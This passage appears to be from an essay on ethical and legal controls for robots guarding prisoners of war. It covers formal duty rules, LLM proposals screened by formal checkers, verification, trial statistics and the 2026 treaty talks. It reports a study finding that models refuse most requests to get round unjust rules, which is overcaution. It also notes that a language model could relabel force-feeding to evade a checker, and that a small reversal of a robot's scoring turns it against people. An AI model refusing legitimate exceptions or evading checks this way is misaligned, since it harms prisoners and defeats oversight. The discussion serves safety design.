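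O(g, t, holds(custody(p), ℓ) ∧ ¬holds(fed(p), ℓ), happens(action(g\*, giveFood(p)), ℓ))

If a prisoner unexpectedly stops eating, the robot's duty depends on how the engineer defined "fed" in the formula. If "fed" becomes true when a tray is within reach, the robot complies by delivering three meals a day, even as the man starves. If it becomes true only when he eats, the duty returns at every meal, and the formula doesn't prohibit the robot from forcing food into his mouth. Both results are bad, but an inspector can discover them by examining the formula before the robot deals with any prisoners. The formula also requires the same treatment for every prisoner.

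A robot told in plain language to treat prisoners "humanely" and give them "enough to eat" could ask a man why he isn't eating. He may be protesting, fasting for his religion, afraid of poison or too ill to swallow. He may also be unable to eat what the camp serves, and Article 26 of the Third Geneva Convention requires captors to take account of prisoners' usual diet. Each reason needs a different response, and the robot might find a suitable one that no engineer had listed. But it might also interpret "enough to eat" as requiring it to force-feed him, or "humanely" as requiring it to leave him alone until he collapses. Describing the same man differently could change the robot's response, and nobody can prove beforehand what that response will be.

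Models may also be worse at making exceptions than this suggests. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases they discussed why the rule might not apply but declined anyway. A robot that did the same might acknowledge that a prisoner's tent-mates are threatening him and still keep him inside because of the curfew.

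Once people have decided what should happen when a prisoner refuses food, formulas can hold the decision firmly. In the notation for defeasible rules, they could be:

- f1: custody(p), mealDue(p) ⇒O offerFood(p)
- f2: refuses(p) ⇒O callDoctor(p)
- f3: custody(p) ⇒O ¬forceFeed(p)

The last rule still binds the robot when the man is close to death, which is when an exception would look most persuasive. A doctor should decide what to do then. But the robot still needs evidence for refuses(p), since a man who hasn't touched his tray may be unconscious. A vision-language model is useful for gathering this evidence because it can look at him and speak to him.

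### A language model with a formal checker

A hybrid design lets a language model propose an action and a formal checker approve it. Research on home robots is moving in this direction. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) and *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) both cite an earlier "safety chip" for enforcing constraints on robots driven by language models. The first also cites work on translating ordinary language into temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". For the prisoner who won't eat, a hybrid could work like this:

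1. The formal part finds that he has missed a meal and creates a task.
2. The language model looks at him, asks what is wrong, and proposes an action from a fixed list.
3. The checker tests the proposal against f1 to f3. It would block force-feeding and pass a call to the doctor.
4. If no proposal has passed after ten minutes, the system alerts the duty officer.

The first and last steps matter as much as the check, because a checker that only blocks proposals has the same gap as Arkin's ethical governor.

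The checker also depends on the model's description of the scene. If the description is "man resting" when he is unconscious, every formula gives the wrong result even though the logic is correct. AutoRT's language model received only a written description and five named objects, and Ahn and colleagues list this limited input among their system's limitations. After Waldner and colleagues added a legal check to a robot arm, perception and prediction also caused most of the remaining failures. A language model could also label force-feeding "assisted nutrition", for which the checker has no rule. The fixed list of actions is meant to prevent this, and separate limits on grip and force would help if it failed.

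Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn images and words directly into movements, so a checker may have no written proposal to test. The checker can still limit speed and force, but it cannot easily tell whether an arm is reaching out to feed a man or to restrain him.

Sermanet and colleagues propose using a second model as the checker instead of formulas. This "safety brain" would be physically separate from the robot's main model and would compare every command with a constitution before it reached the motors. They have not built it, but they tested the check on seven dangerous driving commands. The second model caught five without a constitution or other instructions, and all seven with one of the generated constitutions. With so few cases, a checker that missed a third of such commands would still have about a 6% chance of catching them all. A second language model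 can interpret more situations than a list of formulas covers, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the first.

People can circumvent plain-language rules, so a prohibition on harming prisoners should not exist only as a sentence in a prompt. The ban on force-feeding and the deadline for providing water belong in the formal part of the system, where changing them requires authorization. The language model is better suited to finding out why a prisoner is not eating.

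No fixed set of rules will cover every situation a robot meets. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) starts from this premise. It describes a planner with a store of written safety rules and a small model that selects the ones relevant to the scene. An inspecting model checks for missing rules, which the system adds to the store. This is probably a good way for a kitchen robot to learn, but in a prison camp an officer should approve any new rule about prisoners before it takes effect. Until then, the robot should call a person.

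## Testing the rules and assigning responsibility

An officer who approves a robot for work with prisoners relies on three separate claims:

- The formula is a correct statement of the duty.
- The software follows the formula.
- The robot fulfils the duty when it deals with real prisoners.

Whether the formula expresses the rule correctly, whether the software follows the formula, and whether the robot protects anyone are separate questions. Software can follow a bad definition of "fed" perfectly while a prisoner starves. Lawyers, officers and doctors have to judge the formula, and computer scientists can sometimes prove that the software follows it. Only trials and records of actual use can show whether the robot protects anyone.

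### Comparing the formula with the law

Two teams, each with a lawyer and an engineer, could encode Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention separately and then run the same hundred invented cases through both versions. If the versions disagree about a case, either a team has made a mistake or the law is unsettled. The law is probably unsettled on whether a robot may shoot an unarmed prisoner who outruns it, for example, so a person has to choose a reading and sign it.

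This method reveals disagreements with little effort, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both teams make. If neither team thinks of a deaf prisoner, both formulas may count a shouted warning as sufficient. Former prisoners and camp medics would probably suggest cases that lawyers and engineers overlook.

### Checking every choice the software can make

A model checker searches every state that a program can reach, under stated assumptions, for one that violates a given property. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster used this technique on a small decision-making program with beliefs, goals, plans and a ranking of ethical principles. Their examples concern uncrewed aircraft in emergencies. When every available plan violates some principle, the program chooses the least bad one according to the ranking. The researchers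 verified that the program chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

Engineers use a model checker to check the robot's decision program, but not its image recognition or motor control. The model checker runs the program with every combination of beliefs that those other parts could supply. Ten yes-or-no beliefs have 1,024 combinations, and three successive updates allow more than a billion sequences, so engineers keep the program small and leave out beliefs that cannot affect the property being checked.

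For a guard robot g and any prisoner p, one property could be:

□ (B(g, custody(p)) ∧ B(g, unarmed(p)) → ¬does(g, fireAt(p)))

The symbol □ means "always" and B means "believes", so the formula means that the robot never fires at someone it believes to be an unarmed prisoner. Suppose a prisoner is attacking another with an axe, and the robot adopts a plan to warn the attacker, aim and fire. The attacker drops the axe after the robot has aimed. The robot updates its belief but still fires, because the plan is already running. A model checker would find and print this sequence. Ordinary tests would miss it unless one of them had the attacker drop the axe between the aiming and firing steps. The engineer could then add a check immediately before firing and run the model checker again.

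The same technique can check duties to provide, using the symbol ◇ for "eventually". But a rule that a thirsty prisoner eventually gets water is too weak, because a robot that brings it after a week still complies, so the engineer has to include a clock in the model.

The property covers only what the robot believes, so a robot that mistakes a prisoner's crutch for a rifle can shoot the prisoner without violating it. Investigators can use the method to show that a bad outcome did not come from the decision program.

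### How many trials without a failure

Trials with the whole robot can include its errors of perception. Suppose each trial has the same probability r of harming someone, and no trial affects another. The probability of n trials without harm is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

To support the claim that r is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 5% when r is 0.001:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

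To show that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a robot needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the robot would pass them all no more than 5% of the time.

| Claimed limit on the rate of harm | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
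| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

If each staged surrender takes ten minutes, 3,000 of them take 500 hours, which an army could manage. Testing for neglect takes much longer. If each trial checks whether a robot keeps a prisoner supplied for three days, 3,000 trials would take one robot almost 25 years, or 50 robots about six months. Strictly, any software change that could affect the result also restarts the count.

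Even a limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow about a 22% chance that robots harm at least one person while accepting 250 surrenders, the number of prisoners Ukraine reported from Operation Vivaldi.

Comparing robots with soldiers takes even more data. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot 2 in every 1,000 people who surrender to them and a robot shoots 1. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), researchers would need about 23,500 surrenders to soldiers and the same number to robots. Arkin's claim that robots can behave better than soldiers could be tested in principle, but nobody has nearly this much data.

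### Why staged trials are a weak sample of war

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the robot will face. Staged trials usually fail on both counts. An army might recruit 30 volunteers and have each surrender 100 times. If the robot has trouble with one man's dark gloves, it will have the same trouble in most of his trials. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between trials with the same volunteer reduces the effective number of trials to roughly:

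3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

A perfect record would then support a limit of only about 1 in 90. Using 3,000 volunteers once each would be better, as would varying the site, season and time of day.

Volunteers who act out surrender in tests also know that nobody will shoot them. They have slept and eaten, understand the instructions, and raise both hands. A soldier who surrenders in war may be concussed, have only one working arm, or be crawling through smoke while his own side fires at him. Once enemies discover that a robot doesn't fire at people lying face down, some will lie face down to ambush it, and its users may respond by changing the software.

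Simulation can add millions of trials, but it includes only the dangers its programmers thought of. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for treaty talks in Geneva, supports a draft requirement to test autonomous weapons in realistic and variable operational environments. Such tests would improve the sample but not make it representative, so the army would still have to record what happens after deployment and withdraw the robot if the results are worse than in the trials.

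### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

A count of successful trials means little if all the cases were easy. DARPA's Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme aims to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons and is unrelated to the Google DeepMind benchmark of the same name.

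DARPA chose seven contractors for the work in 2024. One of them, CoVar, planned to represent scenarios and a commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that people and software can read. DARPA does not appear to have published scores for any robot or weapon, so the programme has so far produced mostly plans and methods.

A difficulty scale would let an officer distinguish a robot that had accepted 3,000 surrenders in an empty field from one that had accepted 300 in a burning village. But difficulty for a person may not match difficulty for a machine. A medic can easily recognise a man shivering under a blanket as a patient, while a heat sensor may barely register him. Measuring a robot against its commander's intent could also endanger prisoners, because the commander may intend something unlawful. The scale would have to treat the law as a fixed limit on that intent.

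### Legal review and shadow testing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of an armed guard robot would need its trial results as well as the formula, because a robot that cannot distinguish prisoners from attackers may be unlawful in a camp even if its software contains the right rule.

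The Article 36 review has two gaps for robots used in custody. An unarmed robot that delivers water or counts prisoners is arguably not a weapon, means or method of warfare, so a state could put it into a camp without any review. Software can also change after the review, and an update that alters how the robot recognises a surrender deserves a new review as much as a new gun does. Article 36 does not require states to publish their findings, so outsiders often cannot tell how thorough a review was.

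The ICRC has proposed shadow testing, in which software runs alongside the people doing the work but does not affect what happens. In a camp, the robot's software could watch guards handle 500 requests from prisoners and record what it would have done each time. If it agrees with the guards in 470 cases, an independent inspector should examine the other 30, because the guards may have been wrong in some of them. The inspector should also examine a sample of the agreements, since software that has learned from guards who ignore complaints will ignore the same complaints.

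Shadow testing runs the software on real prisoners' cases while guards make the decisions, which makes it much better than staged trials for testing routine decisions. It is weaker where the robot's presence would change events. A prisoner might tell a guard that his tent-mates are threatening him but say nothing to a machine. If the software would have released a restraint and the guard did not, nobody can know whether the prisoner would have attacked someone if released. The guards must not see the software's suggestions during the test, or they may start to follow them.

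### A small change that reverses an ethical robot

All this evidence applies only to a particular version of the software. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield showed that a small change can turn an ethical robot against the person it served. In their scenario, a person plays a shell game, guessing which cup hides a ball. The robot has the answer, predicts which cup the player is about to choose, and steers the player towards the right one.

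The researchers then changed how the robot valued the possible outcomes. One version competed with the player and used its knowledge to win. Another was aggressive and steered the player towards the wrong cup. Both versions still needed to know the answer and predict the player's choice, but they used these abilities against the player instead of helping.

The same reversal is possible with their rescue robot from 2017. Replacing the human's predicted safety, s, with 1 − s in its scoring would make the robot prefer the options that bring the human closest to danger. Reversing a guard robot that has detailed information about prisoners' injuries would be worse, because the robot could use that information to choose how to hurt each man.

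Engineers can make tampering harder by computing a digital fingerprint of the tested software and programming the robot not to start if the fingerprint has changed. This stops a thief or a careless technician, but not an official authorized to approve new versions. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that ethical robots need laws and institutions around them. Their experiments support this conclusion but do not show that ethical robots make misuse more likely overall, since someone who wants a cruel robot can also build one from scratch.

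### Overriding the robot

Arkin's architecture includes a component called the responsibility advisor, which records who has authorised the robot to use lethal force. Before a mission, it shows the operator the robot's orders and limits, and the operator has to accept responsibility explicitly. During the mission, the operator can override the ethical governor in two ways:

- The operator can stop an attack that the governor has allowed.
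- The operator can order an attack that the governor has blocked. The advisor then explains which constraint the attack would violate and records that the operator has accepted responsibility for it.

An operator should be able to stop an attack immediately and without justification, because delay could kill someone. Forcing an attack that the governor has blocked should be slow and difficult. Arkin allows it because the governor may be wrong, but this reason is weak when the target is already a prisoner. A designer could disable the override whenever the target has an open custody record. In rare cases, the governor might then wrongly block a shot that was the only way to save another prisoner. That risk seems reasonable to accept, because the change would also prevent a vengeful operator from using the robot to shoot a prisoner.

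An order to stop can endanger people in custody, as when an operator cancels a water delivery to forty people because he wants the robot to carry ammunition. The software should treat that order like an order to force an attack. It should show the operator which duty he is about to breach, require his name and a reason, and alert someone else who can bring the water.

### Whether anybody is responsible

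A record of overrides identifies whoever overruled the robot, but it does not identify anyone to blame when the robot harms a prisoner without an override. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a responsibility gap. He was writing about machines that learn, whose makers cannot fully predict what they will do. Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument runs roughly as follows:

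1. A war is fought justly only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed that the weapon might choose wrong targets, and could not predict its choices.
3. The commander is not responsible for choices he did not control.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the deaths, so using the weapon is wrong.

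The claim about the commander is the easiest to dispute. He may not control which person the weapon kills, but he decides to send it. If he knows it shoots one in every hundred surrendering soldiers and sends it against a hundred who are likely to surrender, he can hardly call the resulting death an accident. A defender of Sparrow can answer that taking a risk is different from choosing a death, and that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine becomes harder to predict. But unpredictability is a reason not to send the weapon, and a commander who sends it anyway is at fault, even if his fault is recklessness and not murder.

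International criminal law makes it hard to convict a commander for recklessly deploying a robot. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a conviction generally requires intent and knowledge, and recklessness is usually not enough. Article 28, on command responsibility, makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. That rule assumes a subordinate has committed a crime, which a robot cannot do. Prosecutors could still charge commanders for their own conduct, and a state can make reckless deployment an offence in its military law.

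A state can be responsible for a robot's actions even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation where the case demands it. Soldiers who send out a robot are members of those forces, so the state is responsible for the consequences. Critics can fairly object that compensation paid by the state punishes nobody, and that a prisoner's family may have no court in which to claim it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, lists the erosion of accountability among the reasons for new law.

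The responsibility gap is probably narrower in custody than in attack. When a robot shoots a stranger in a field, the only human decision may have come hours earlier. A prisoner who dies of thirst has been in the captor's power for days, and many people had time to notice. One person might have set the hours between drinks, another assigned a single robot to forty men, and a third ignored the alarm. Each will probably blame the others or the software. Giving every prisoner a named officer with a duty to check on him in person would make it much harder to shift the blame.

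### United States policy

The main United States policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is weaker than requiring a person to approve each attack. The directive also requires realistic testing and legal review. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

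The directive is internal policy, so it can change without a vote in Congress. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a robot that only guarded or supplied prisoners. Article 36 might not cover such a robot either.

Separate guidance on targeting has moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. In the new text, the Pentagon envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a human initiates them at present. It also writes that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational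 decisions".

The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present. The change would matter to someone trying to surrender. When the operator is distracted, a robot that needs a person to start each attack does not fire, but one that a person only monitors does.

### What states decided in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively harmful or indiscriminate effects. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. According to a United Nations transcript, on 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report listing elements that a future agreement could contain.

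The ICRC's working paper describes the July draft of that report. The draft would have prohibited lethal autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required human judgement and control, and required that weapons identify and select targets with adequate predictability and reliability. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because of the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also warned that such weapons could spread to law enforcement. The proposed ban would rule out an autonomous guard robot that fired lethal weapons at prisoners, but not a remote-controlled one. None of the provisions the ICRC discusses concerns food, water or medical care.

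Governments weakened the text before adopting it in September, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. The Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any state can block a proposal.

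By Løvold's account, the draft mandate at about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate".

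The states agreed to keep working on an instrument until 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The expert group can recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, therefore argued that a binding treaty remains possible, in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

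Nakamitsu is right that the decision leaves the possibility open, but it gives Russia and the United States no new reason to accept binding rules, and either can still block them. The alternative is to negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 states in a United Nations General Assembly committee supported a call for negotiations, according to the ICRC statement that A News quotes. States banned anti-personnel mines through a separate process in 1997, after the CCW had only restricted them, though neither the United States nor Russia has joined that ban.
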